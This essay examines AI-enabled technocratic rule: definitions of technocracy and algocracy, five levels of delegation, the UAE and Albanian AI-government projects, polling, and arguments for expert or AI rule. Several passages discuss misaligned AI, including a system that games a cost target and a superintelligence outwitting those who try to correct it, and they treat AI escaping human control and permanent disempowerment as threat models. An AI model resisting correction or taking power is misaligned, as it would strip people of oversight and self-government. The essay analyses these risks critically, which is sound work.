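# AI-enabled technocratic rule: golden age or extinction, and how to assess the scenarios

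## What is AI-enabled technocratic rule, and what would count as a golden age?

AI-enabled technocratic rule is government in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or experts using them, hold effective decision-making power. No country has it in full, but many have parts of it. Public agencies already use algorithms to allocate benefits, look for tax fraud and direct policing, as Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019) describe in *Algorithmic governance*. The concept combines the old proposal that the people who know most should govern with the newer idea that computers might come to know more than any of them.

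Supporters of AI-enabled technocratic rule expect abundance and honest, competent administration. Critics expect anything from a bureaucracy that nobody can argue with to human extinction. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from people using the same phrase for very different arrangements, from a mayor who asks a chatbot about potholes to a machine that nobody can switch off.

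### Technocracy, epistocracy, algocracy

Technocracy is government in which authority rests on expertise rather than election. *Two Types of Technocrat and Their Relation to Democracy* reports that academics usually use the term to mean power exercised through special knowledge or justified by it. These are different, since a ruler may appeal to expertise without using much of it. Pure technocracies are hard to find. Partial technocracy is common, as when an elected government leaves interest rates to unelected central bankers and keeps most other decisions for itself.

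William H. Smyth, a California engineer, is usually credited with introducing the word "technocracy" in its modern meaning in 1919. He used it to describe a fairly democratic system in which the people would rule, and scientists and engineers would be the servants who made their rule effective.

The North American technocracy movement of the 1930s was more ambitious. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* describes its leader as a self-taught engineer whom government investigators had charged with "gross waste, inefficiency, and shoddy workmanship" on a wartime nitrates project. Scott held that energy could measure all human effort. Under his plan, engineers would survey how much energy each industry used, then take over production and eliminate whatever went into profits and luxuries. Every citizen would receive an equal share of the year's energy in certificates,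 which would expire at year's end so that nobody could accumulate capital. Harold Loeb, the movement's best promoter, promised such plenty that people would work about four hours a day, four days a week.

In the winter of 1932–33, at least a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Technocracy clubs may have had as many as 250,000 members at their height. Then Scott gave a disastrous speech on national radio, and the press turned on him. The clubs lasted for years afterwards but never came close to power. American Heritage questions why engineers would be more disinterested than anyone else once they had complete control. Scott had no good answer, and the question is still hard for anyone who proposes rule by experts.

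Epistocracy is government in which political power is distributed according to knowledge. The philosopher David Estlund coined the word from the Greek for knowledge in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), to name a system he wanted to resist. His test case is a mild version, John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century proposal to give everyone a vote and the better educated more than one. Brennan's *Against Democracy* argues that rule by the knowledgeable may beat democracy and deserves a trial. Epistocracy differs from technocracy because it doesn't have to put experts in office. A surgeon given a second vote would not become a technocrat, whereas a central bank governor is one even with a single vote.

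Algocracy is government organised around computer algorithms that structure, recommend or make public decisions. The sociologist A. Aneesh developed the term while studying people in India who worked online for American corporations. In *Global Labor* (2009), he argued that software kept their work in order, even though no manager supervised them and no single firm contained them. Prices guide what people do in a market, and legal rules guide them in a bureaucracy. In an algocracy the program does this, because workers can take only the steps it allows. The technocrats of the 1930s similarly argued that if passengers insisted on riding on a streetcar's dangerous outer platform, fines would never stop them, and the solution was to build a streetcar without one.

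In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher extends the term "algocracy" to public decisions such as audits, trials and new laws. He uses it for systems in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind a decision, and so shape what the humans in the system can see and do. He also links it to epistocracy, or rule by the wise, because people may favour either one in the expectation of better answers. He doubts that better answers alone give anyone the right to rule. His definition excludes computers seizing a government and running it for their own ends, so an algocracy can exist with simple software and humans in every office. AI-enabled technocratic rule covers both algocracy in Danaher's sense and the computer takeover he excludes.

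### How much the system decides

Suppose a county needs twelve kilometres of road resurfaced and four firms send in bids. The county could choose among five levels of delegation to an AI system.

1. Advise. The system compares the bids and points out that one firm finished its last two jobs late. Officials weigh this and make the choice themselves.
2. Draft. The system ranks the bids and writes the award letter, with reasons. Nothing happens until an official signs it.
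3. Decide subject to veto. The system picks the winner, and the letter goes out on Friday unless an official stops it.
4. Decide finally. The system awards the contract and no official can block the award. The county still wrote the rule that the system applies, say, the cheapest bid that meets the safety standard.
5. Set the goals. The system settles what the county should want from its roads: low cost, fewer accidents, less traffic past the school. It may conclude that the money should go to a clinic.

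The step from drafting to deciding subject to veto looks small, and I think people underrate it.

 When the system only drafts, a busy official causes a delay. When it decides subject to veto, a busy official causes a contract.

Writers on automation more often ask whether humans are in, on or out of the loop, terms that Danaher borrows from the debate over military drones. With a human in the loop, a drone fires only on command. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself, but a person watching can override it, and with humans out of the loop, nobody can override it. An official is in the loop when the AI advises or drafts, on the loop when it decides subject to veto, and out of the loop when its decision is final.

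This scheme doesn't cover who sets the goals, because the loop concerns only who approves an action. An official could sign every road contract in the county and still have no say in what the roads are for.

The formal level of delegation is best read as an upper limit on how much control the humans have. Katzenbach and Ulbricht consider the split between in and out of the loop too crude for the ways people and machines work together, and they add that organisations and social norms also constrain the human. For example, if an official has forty award letters to sign before lunch and must write a memo each time she disagrees with the software, the system officially only drafts decisions but in practice comes close to making the final ones. Some systems also rely on patterns too complex to explain in ordinary language, and Danaher points out that a human in the loop may then be unable to second-guess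 them.

### Who holds the final power

A county that lets software award its road contracts has not thereby handed over the county. What matters for that is who can change the system's instructions, replace it or switch it off, and make the change stick. There are three possible answers, and each gives a different form of AI-enabled technocratic rule:

- elected politicians hold final power and use AI to govern;
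- an unelected elite, of experts or of company owners, holds final power and uses AI to govern;
- the AI system itself holds final power.

The form of rule and the level of delegation can vary separately. An elected council can let an AI system make the final decision on every contract and still be in charge, provided the council can end the arrangement at its next meeting. A company whose system only advises could end up governing if nobody outside the company can check the advice.

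Arguments that work for one form of technocratic rule often fail for another. The oldest argument is that those who know most should rule. Estlund notes that a person may know what is best and not choose it, but he assumes for the sake of argument that his wise rulers would act for the public good. Elected politicians who use AI need this assumption least, since voters can remove them. The case for rule by a corporate elite depends on it almost entirely. Better AI would make the owners better informed, but it is hard to see how it would make them more public-spirited.

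For rule by the AI system itself, the same worry becomes the problem of alignment, which is how well the system's goals match what the people it serves intend or value. Suppose the county tells its system to minimise the cost per kilometre. The system picks the firm that lays the thinnest asphalt able to pass inspection, not out of malice but because the instruction left out something everybody took for granted. Somebody will notice the problem with the road after the first hard frost. Such a mistake is more serious if the system controls the treasury and the police, and far more serious if it can outwit the people who try to correct it.

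That last possibility brings in superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Estlund takes from Aristotle an argument against rule by the wise. The best person in a group at some test will usually do worse alone than the top several people working together, so even the wisest rulers ought to consult others. Aristotle allowed one exception, a person so far above everyone else that consultation would add nothing. A superintelligence might qualify, though no committee of economists does, so on competence alone the case for rule by an AI system could be stronger than the case for any human technocracy. But the exception doesn't show that the system would be aligned, and a very competent ruler with the wrong aims is worse than an incompetent one.

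Honesty is another supposed advantage of computers that is weaker under an unelected elite. A computer has no relatives who would profit from a paving contract, which is a fair reason to let it choose the contractor. But under such an elite, someone who would profit from the contract may own the computer.

Objections have the same problem. Estlund argues that even if education helps people rule wisely, the educated may disproportionately share racial or class biases that cancel the benefit. This is an objection to a human elite. Applying it to an AI system requires other evidence, about the data and rules behind that system. Such evidence is not scarce, and Katzenbach and Ulbricht treat biased data as one of the field's recurring concerns. Likewise, the fear that AI will escape human control is a reason to oppose rule by AI systems, and to worry about any arrangement that might slide into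 it. But it is not a reason to oppose an elite whose AI does exactly as it is told, because the danger there is that the AI obeys.

### What would count as a golden age

A golden age here means a large, lasting and widely shared rise in living standards, under competent and honest administration, in which people keep the power to change how they are governed. The last condition is disputable, since someone who judges governments purely by results would drop it. They would then have to count a comfortable population with no say over its rulers as a success. Scott's later plans for a technocratic state, for example, offered equal shares and a great deal of leisure, but also, according to American Heritage, an armed dictatorship ready to enforce contentment. Keeping the condition makes this dispute explicit, whereas dropping it would settle the question by definition.

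We should compare a golden age with four other outcomes, some of which are existential catastrophes. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, meaning what present and future generations could still achieve and become. The second part of the definition covers catastrophes with many survivors. For example, a permanent world dictatorship could keep billions of people alive but prevent nearly everything they might have done. A terrible war would not qualify if humanity recovered from it.

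| Outcome | What it means | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Golden age | Large, lasting, shared gains, and people can still change how they are governed | No |
| Ordinary improvement | Roads cost less and permits arrive sooner; politics goes on much as before | No |
| Disempowerment | Humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose effective influence over how society is run | Only if it is permanent and costs humanity most of its potential |
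| Lock-in under a bad regime | An oppressive or badly mistaken regime becomes practically impossible to reverse | Only if it is permanent and costs humanity most of its potential |
| Extinction | No humans remain | Yes |

Some rows overlap. If an AI system took power permanently and ruled badly, that would be both disempowerment and lock-in. If a small group of people used AI to make themselves impossible to remove, they would keep plenty of influence while everyone else lost theirs. Ordinary improvement also has a counterpart, ordinary failure. For example, the county's system awards contracts badly for two years, a local newspaper finds out, and the council scraps the system.

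"Golden age or extinction" covers only the top and bottom rows of that table. If someone gave a golden age a 10% chance and extinction 5%, for illustration, the remaining 85% would belong to outcomes the slogan omits. The slogan also encourages the mistaken inference that if AI is unlikely to kill everyone, it will make them rich and free. Different outcomes also call for different precautions. A right of appeal against automated decisions is a good remedy for unfair road contracts but a poor one for a superintelligence with the wrong aims. Research that makes AI systems more obedient could reduce the risk of extinction but leave a would-be dictator better equipped.

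The technocrats of the 1930s presented the public with similar extremes. In his radio speech of January 1933, Scott denied that the movement was forecasting chaos or doom, but American Heritage recounts that he also forecast that things would get steadily worse unless technocracy replaced the existing order. His followers later predicted that the price system would collapse in 1937, and then that it would collapse before 1940, but neither the collapse nor the four-hour day happened.

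## How far have governments gone, and do citizens want it?

Two governments have promised to give AI far more than an advisory role. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) says that AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with limited supervision, will take on half of its government's work. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister and the job of awarding public contracts. At the end of November 2026, both projects were still mostly plans, although Albania's chatbot was in use for a simpler task.

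### Half of the UAE's government

On 23 April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that the government would have two years to move 50% of its sectors and services to AI agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the state news agency WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026). The plan aims to lower costs, raise productivity and speed up services. On X he wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", as The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two* reported. Taken literally, this means AI would make decisions subject to veto, and perhaps final decisions.

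Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that runs it. In May the Cabinet approved the first list of services to convert and had every ministry form a team under its own minister, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. So ministers and directors general are checking their own government's work, and WAM reports that they will be assessed partly on how fast they adopt the new standards. A director graded on speed will be tempted to add a chatbot to the passport form and report that the whole service has been transformed. Outside scrutiny might catch this, but The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* notes that the country lacks democratic checks and has limited press freedom.

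The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, along with a shared platform called FedAI. Ministries will build and run their agents on FedAI, reach it through a single secure gateway, and share tools instead of each paying for its own. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the government's targets, which are to train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time its operations take by at least half, and improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90%. The last target is hard to interpret, because an office that already gets 80 permits in 100 right can't get 90% more of them right. It presumably means 90% fewer mistakes, or a score on some internal scale. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 companies and other partners joined FedAI two days after the Cabinet meeting.

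The promise may also have weakened between April and November. The strategy would move half of operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI", a phrase broad enough to include an official signing off an agent's draft. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls it a strategy for "assistive AI", though that is probably a different translation. Yet The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes agents that manage government processes "with little human intervention". Depending on which phrase is accurate, the UAE is aiming for anywhere from the second to the fourth level of delegation.

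Half of a government is also hard to measure. Suppose a ministry offers a hundred services, and two of them, visas and work permits, account for most of its workload. Converting those two would change far more of its work than converting fifty of the others.

Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the 50% target is achievable if it means "AI-assisted or AI-enabled services", especially simple ones with high volumes. He thought that trust, governance and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC said that the UAE has most of the computing power it needs, and that the hard part is redesigning the policies and procedures the agents would follow. He wants the government to sort decisions in advance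 into those software may make alone, those a human must review and those humans must lead.

The UAE's work so far has mostly been preparation. In the first phase, it trained staff, reviewed services and chose priorities, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian report based on WAM's. Mira, an assistant that will let people ask for government services in their own words, opens to the public in March 2027. Its first tasks will include work permits and passports.

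In September the prime minister also unveiled Cabinet AI Advisor. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes it as 32 specialised assistants that analyse proposed policies and laws, compare them with past Cabinet decisions and give ministers a final recommendation on each. Its role is formally only advisory, but it is the part of the programme closest to real political power because it works on laws rather than individual permits. Its influence will depend on how often ministers disagree with it.

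None of this takes final power from the people who already held it. The UAE's rulers set the goals, choose the suppliers and can cancel the project. This is the case of an unelected elite governing through AI, although the elite is made up of ruling families rather than the engineers the 1930s technocrats wanted.

### Albania's AI minister

In January 2025 the Albanian government added a chatbot called Diella ("sun") to e-Albania, its website for public services. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would become minister for public procurement. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), it would assess each bid independently and help make Albania a country where public tenders are "100% free of corruption". Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek report from the time, says Rama announced that Diella would manage and award all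 public tenders. It adds that the government had given no details of human oversight or safeguards against manipulation of the bot.

An AI system that awards every contract makes final decisions, which is the fourth of the five levels. But the claim weakened almost immediately. That month, Diella's avatar told a furious parliament, "I'm not here to replace human beings, but to help them", in a speech that WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) replayed. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* also notes that the government would not delegate procurement exclusively to Diella.

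In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took measures against eight people. The director general of the National Agency for the Information Society, which built the AI minister, was placed under house arrest, as was her deputy. Tirana Times (2025) reports that prosecutors suspect the two of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated public tenders. A month later prosecutors had not formally charged either of them, according to the Kosovo outlet Koha, and Rama said "we have to wait and see". By August 2026 prosecutors were also alleging kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which cited an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists.

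These are allegations, and no court had convicted anyone when 24 Orë's *OCCRP* summarised the same investigation. It also notes that the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. This accusation of intent fits poorly with a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, carried in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), which found no sign that anybody had misused Diella. The case against the agency still weakens Rama's argument that the bot has no personal interests, because the people who build and run it may have many.

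Meanwhile, the target date kept changing. In January 2026 the New York Times wrote that Diella would soon summarise bids to help determine which bidder was best qualified, according to Radio Nacional's Albanian version, *NY Times për Diellën*. In March, Rama said the reform should be finished in 2027 (NOA, 2026). In an undated government notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* (Media and Information Agency), the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn.

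On 17 November 2026, fourteen months after the appointment, Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing. According to the official text, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë, siguri*, he said the government was now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. Diella would open a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so that firms need not collect paperwork before bidding. It would also oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids, but according to the agency's summary of his remarks, humans will still make the decisions. Rama added that losing bidders will be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", as quoted in *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. At the same event, he announced a second AI system for procurement.

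The Constitutional Court had already reached a similar position. In October it rejected a request by 39 opposition lawmakers to annul the decrees behind Diella, mainly because it could not review such decrees and the lawmakers lacked standing. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports the court's warning that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers. The court's full reasons, reported in Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*, leave responsibility with whichever official the law names. They treat Diella, the world's first AI minister, as a data-processing platform with no legal personality, so it is not legally a minister.

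Albania has scaled back its plan for AI in procurement from making final decisions to a role between advising and drafting, and it has yet to build the system. Koha reports that in December 2025 German foreign-policy experts credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial. It is hard to see how they could know this, since Diella had not yet started working on bids.

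People do use Diella for its original job, in which it finds the right service and prepares the document they ask for. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* transcribes a video message in which the government claims over 3 million interactions since January 2025, more than 160,000 documents issued with Diella's help, and about 20,000 interactions a day for the newest version. These are the government's own counts, and an interaction doesn't necessarily solve the user's problem. The New York Times report credits this service with cutting out bribes for quick paperwork. Much of that credit surely belongs to e-Albania, which is older than Diella, because an ordinary web form also lets people apply without bribing anyone.

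Rama's own figures make a similar point about procurement. In 2012, he said in November, officials negotiated 31% of procurement procedures directly, without advertising them, and last year only 2.4%. If that is right, Albania made a large improvement without any AI minister. (The allegations against the agency are a reminder that a tender can look competitive on paper and be rigged anyway.)

### What people say when pollsters ask

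The best-known polls on replacing politicians with AI come from IE University in Madrid. In *European Tech Insights* (2019), the university asked roughly 2,500 people in eight European countries whether they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country. A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. Support was highest in the Netherlands, at 43%, and was about 30% in Britain.

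The 2021 edition asked 2,769 people in eleven countries whether they supported reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to the respondent's data. In Europe 51% were in favour, with 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy and 56% in Estonia, and in China 75% were. But 69% of British respondents were against it, as were 60% of Americans, 56% of the Dutch and 54% of Germans.

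The country figures make it doubtful that European support doubled in two years. If 56% of the Dutch were against the idea in 2021, at most 44% were for it, about the same as in 2019. By the same calculation, support in Britain was at most 31%, also nearly unchanged. The two surveys covered different sets of countries and asked different questions, and either difference could account for much of the jump.

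The 2021 question combines a proposal to have fewer politicians, which is popular in many places on its own, with a proposal to give their seats to an algorithm. Someone who supports only the first still has to answer yes or no, and may well say yes. The question is also milder than it sounds, because an algorithm with only some of the seats can still be outvoted. The 2019 wording doesn't mention politicians, but it leaves open whether anyone could overrule the AI.

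Distrust of politicians affects the answers in much the same way. A voter who rates politicians two out of ten for trustworthiness and AI three will pick the AI, and a newspaper will report that she wants AI to govern her, even though she trusts neither. Oscar Jonsson, one of the researchers behind the 2021 survey, told CNBC at the time that the result reflected a decades-long decline in belief in democracy. If so, the polls measure disappointment with parliaments at least as much as confidence in AI. To separate the two, a pollster could offer other replacements for politicians, such as a panel of judges or citizens chosen by lot, and see whether people still prefer AI. The Chinese result has to be interpreted separately, because people there don't choose their national leaders in competitive elections and would be giving up something different.

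Both surveys also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so most respondents were judging AI they had never talked to, and the figures are not reliable evidence of what citizens want in 2026. More recent figures from the UAE measure other things. The National cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy KPMG that found people there well above the global average in optimism about AI, and the government reports 92% satisfaction with its priority digital services. People can like AI and enjoy renewing a licence by phone without wanting an AI agent to decide whether they get one.

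In Albania, distrust extended to the AI as well. Reporter.gr describes a mixed public reaction to Diella's appointment and quotes social media users who predicted that "even Diella will be corrupt in Albania". A few online jokes don't represent public opinion, but the people who made them had noticed that the politicians they distrust would be the ones installing the AI, which the pollsters' questions leave out.

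## Why might rule by AI and experts bring a golden age?

Supporters give four reasons to expect an AI ruler to govern well: it could know more than voters and officials, it would have nothing to gain from office, it could plan an economy, and it could stick to projects that outlast an election. People tend to treat these as one argument, but they rest on different premises, so one can be wrong even if the others are right. Distrust of politicians may explain why people would try an AI ruler, but it is no reason to think the AI would govern well.

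### Knowledge

The most developed argument from knowledge is in Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, which is about human voters. Brennan starts with a jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant. Nobody should enforce that verdict, even if the defendant happens to be guilty. He generalises this into a competence principle, under which it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects greatly, through decisions made incompetently or by people who are incompetent or morally unreasonable. Governments do all of these things, and in a democracy voters choose who governs, so they owe their fellow citizens competence, just as jurors owe it to the defendant.

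Brennan thinks many voters fall short, and that their ignorance is often rational. Suppose a vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would leave the voter $1,000 better off. Learning which candidate is better would be worth a tenth of a cent to her, so it isn't worth her time. Brennan says the same holds for altruists, but this is less convincing. If the better candidate would bring $1,000 to each of ten million people, the same vote is worth $10,000 to someone who cares about all of them equally.

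Brennan's remedy is to limit the vote to citizens who can show enough competence, perhaps by passing an exam. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, makes a related argument for giving power to AI. He argues that a society should settle its basic moral values and then carry out the policies that best satisfy them. AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies, at least in some areas of science, engineering and economics, so it should have the power to do so. Sætra asks readers to assume that AI has this ability, and he grants that the argument fails without it.

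Brennan's principle sets a minimum standard of competence but leaves open whether anyone who meets it should be in charge. More capable AI is therefore not enough to get from Brennan's position to Sætra's. A competent surgeon keeps her licence when a better one moves to town, and an AI that outperformed every economist would likewise not disqualify the economists, or the voters who had passed the exam. Sætra needs the stronger claim that the best policies should be adopted, and the main objection is that people disagree about what "best" means.

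Brennan himself gives an example in which one candidate would weaken civil liberties and help the economy grow, while the other would protect civil liberties and cause a recession. An expert might predict the size of the recession, but economics cannot show how much liberty would justify it. Schmidt and Sorota, in *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, object to algocracy on the grounds that algorithms can optimise efficiency but cannot decide between competing values. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, add that there is no established science for choosing what goal a government should optimise.

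Sætra argues that people should keep choosing the values while AI works out the means. This works for deciding which of two vaccines prevents more deaths. It is much harder for a national budget, because almost every line involves a choice between values. A parliament can't tell an AI in advance how many hospital beds a kilometre of railway is worth, or how much worse it is to lose a job at 58 than at 28. The AI would have to make these judgments itself, and they are a large part of what politicians do.

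Many political disputes are about facts. Two parties that both want less burglary may disagree about whether longer prison sentences reduce it. Better knowledge would help there, and AI might be a better source of it than the best-informed humans. *Against Epistocracy* (2019) points to frequent disagreement among social scientists and a strong link between political knowledge and dogmatism, so an exam for voters might select dogmatic people. An AI could be less attached to its opinions, but if it learns from the same disagreeing experts, it could also pick up their mistakes.

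### Incentives

Human rulers often put their own careers, friends and finances ahead of the public. An AI with no such interests could pursue whatever goals it was given. Sætra suggests that if power corrupts, it is an advantage that AI has no "morally corruptible nature". A post on the blog fchaubard makes the popular version of this argument by comparing today's politicians with Demerzel, a fictional robot from the *Foundation* stories who has no desires of her own and can't own property. A government would have to build a real machine with those qualities and find a way to check that it had them.

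The argument is strongest for petty corruption, such as officials delaying a permit until they get a small bribe. If officials often do this, replacing them could save money and spare people some humiliation.

The main objection is that the AI's owners and designers have interests even if the AI has none. Sætra accepts much of this. He imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that nobody understands but that reliably makes better policy than human experts. If God had made the box, he says, we should use it. But companies make real AI systems, and he notes that most of their creators aim to maximise profit. He therefore wants a human council to supervise the system, though its members would presumably have personal interests too.

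Corruption could also become more concentrated, because someone who can secretly change the AI's instructions can change every permit in the country, not just the one they could get by bribing a permit officer.

Ambition can also improve government. A mayor who wants to be re-elected has a reason to get the bins emptied, even if she doesn't care about bins. Elections give no such incentive to an AI that doesn't want to stay in office, so how well it governs depends entirely on whether it has the right goals. Removing selfish incentives therefore makes alignment more important.

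### Calculation

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) traces the debate over whether a central authority could plan an economy to the economist Ludwig von Mises, who attacked socialism in 1920. Mises argued that if the state owns every factory and mine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no genuine market prices. Without those prices, a planner can't tell which way of producing something is wasteful. A company choosing between a gas-fired power station and a dam would add up the cost of each, but a planner would have only amounts of gas, concrete and engineers' time, with no common unit for comparing them.

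In the 1930s Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, without solving the whole economy at once. If concrete piles up in the yards, the board lowers its price, and if builders run short, the board raises it. Fernández Salguero (2026) remarks in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* that the debate therefore involved an algorithm from early on.

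In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that finding the best allocation of resources would be a problem of logic if one mind had all the facts about what people want, what resources exist and how to use them. But no mind has all these facts. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises Hayek as claiming that such knowledge is dispersed, tied to particular situations and often too quick to change for anyone to centralise it. Markets get around this with prices. When a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and a plumber a thousand miles away switches to plastic pipe. Neither he nor the mine's operators need to know about the other's circumstances.

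A modern planner would find the computing much easier than Lange's board would have. The standard method comes from the economist Wassily Leontief. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes 0.4 units of electricity, and making a unit of electricity takes 0.1 tonnes of steel. Households want 90 tonnes of steel and 60 units of electricity. The economy must then produce 100 of each, because power stations will use 10 tonnes of steel and steelworks will use 40 units of electricity. In general, if x is total output, d is what final users want and A is the table of input requirements, then x = Ax + d. A computer can solve this for a great many products. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, says that even opponents now accept that computation should not be an issue. But it calls the other half of the problem, that the planner would not know what to compute, "still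 very valid".

#### Could AI collect what people know?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this half of the argument too. Much useful knowledge is tacit, meaning people have it but can't easily put it into words. AI can learn some of it from recordings, sensors and sales data, and headquarters can then copy it for almost nothing. Firms started moving decisions to the centre long before modern AI. In the 1980s, headquarters at the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The chain's co-founder said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

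Their model shows when central ownership should produce more than local ownership. It has a headquarters and two local café managers. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, and let α be the value of her effort when she works alone, as a fraction of its value when she works with headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.4, this condition is met when joint direction makes her effort more than 2.2 times as valuable. But if she can't pass on what she knows about the neighbourhood, headquarters gets no benefit from owning her café, and local ownership always produces more. This is Hayek's argument, and AI undermines it by making her knowledge transferable.

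The required λ also depends on how much headquarters can keep track of. If a chain has 100 cafés and headquarters can track only 20, the required λ is about five times as high as it would be if headquarters could track them all. AI lowers the required λ by processing more information at once.

The model describes what would follow if AI could extract local knowledge, but researchers disagree about whether it can. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes two recent positions. Budding argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in one technical sense, while Collins and Thorne hold that the judgement scientists use to decide which papers to take seriously forms in conversation within small, closed groups that the models can't currently reach. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list rare cases and idiosyncratic tastes among the things AI learns badly, though they expect this list to shrink.

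#### What if people lie to the planner?

A factory manager whose bonus depends on meeting a target has good reason to understate what the factory can make. If he expects a steel shortage, he will ask for twice the steel he needs. He could easily put what he knows into words, but he would rather not share it. More computing power only lets the planner draw conclusions from false figures faster. AI could help by comparing his reports with electricity use or satellite pictures, but he will also have an AI to help him write the reports.

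Other knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. Nobody can look up how many people will buy a product that hasn't been invented, and a planner trained on past sales has little evidence for predicting demand for it. An economy that allocated existing goods perfectly could still fall behind one that kept inventing new ones.

Fernández Salguero's simulation shows how hard this is to test. It compares a computerised planner with a simulated market in an artificial economy of 150 sectors, and scores each on unmet needs, inequality, corruption, pollution and other harms. The planner's average loss was about 0.10 and the market's about 0.31 (lower is better). But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner. The planner knows the production table and the firms don't use it, about 41% of sectors in a typical run have no firm at all, and the program sets the planner's violations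 of rights to zero. An experiment on lying found that false reports brought no advantage, but only for one kind of exaggeration under one set of penalties.

Modern AI would probably plan an economy much better than any twentieth-century ministry did, but that doesn't show it would beat a market in which every firm also has modern AI. The cookie chain Mrs. Fields could run its shops from the centre and still buy flour at a market price, and customers who disliked its plan could buy from a competitor. People who disliked a national planner's decisions would have no competitor to turn to.

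The calculation debate also has less bearing on AI rule than people expect, because who governs doesn't determine whether the economy is centrally planned. An AI ruler that found central planning wasteful could leave markets alone, and an elected parliament could set up a planning board with as much computing power as it needed.

### Coordination and long horizons

Politicians can lose elections over unpopular measures whose benefits often come only under their successors. If a sea wall takes twenty years to build, three governments may lose elections over it before it protects anyone. A ruler that doesn't face elections could give long-term benefits their proper weight. Sætra makes a similar case for AI, arguing that politics requires balancing short-term and long-term consequences. He suggests that AI could detect disease outbreaks and adjust the response to a society's tolerance for risk.

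Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give a reason to expect a central authority to coordinate better. Their argument is about firms, but the arithmetic applies elsewhere. Ten units need 90 one-way links to deal directly with one another, but only ten if they all deal with a hub. The hub can also enforce a plan by cutting off anyone who breaks it. In a pandemic, this could stop neighbouring regions from bidding against each other for the same masks.

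Climate change and arms races are harder, because they involve several governments. Suppose there are ten countries, and each can cut its emissions at a cost of 3, which brings a benefit of 1 to every country. If they all cut, each gains 10 at a cost of 3. But each country's own cut brings it a benefit of only 1, so it does better by polluting, whatever the others do. An AI president whose goal is to serve that country will make the same calculation and keep polluting. An arms race has the same structure, and two AI rulers might also run it faster, which would make it more dangerous.

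So rule by AI within each country would not solve these problems by itself. Either one ruler must have authority over all the countries, like the benevolent AI dictator that the physicist Max Tegmark has imagined, or the countries must be able to make agreements and check that everyone keeps them. AI could help with agreements by searching for terms that both sides would accept and watching for violations. It could do this without governing anyone, though it would need good data and the parties' consent.

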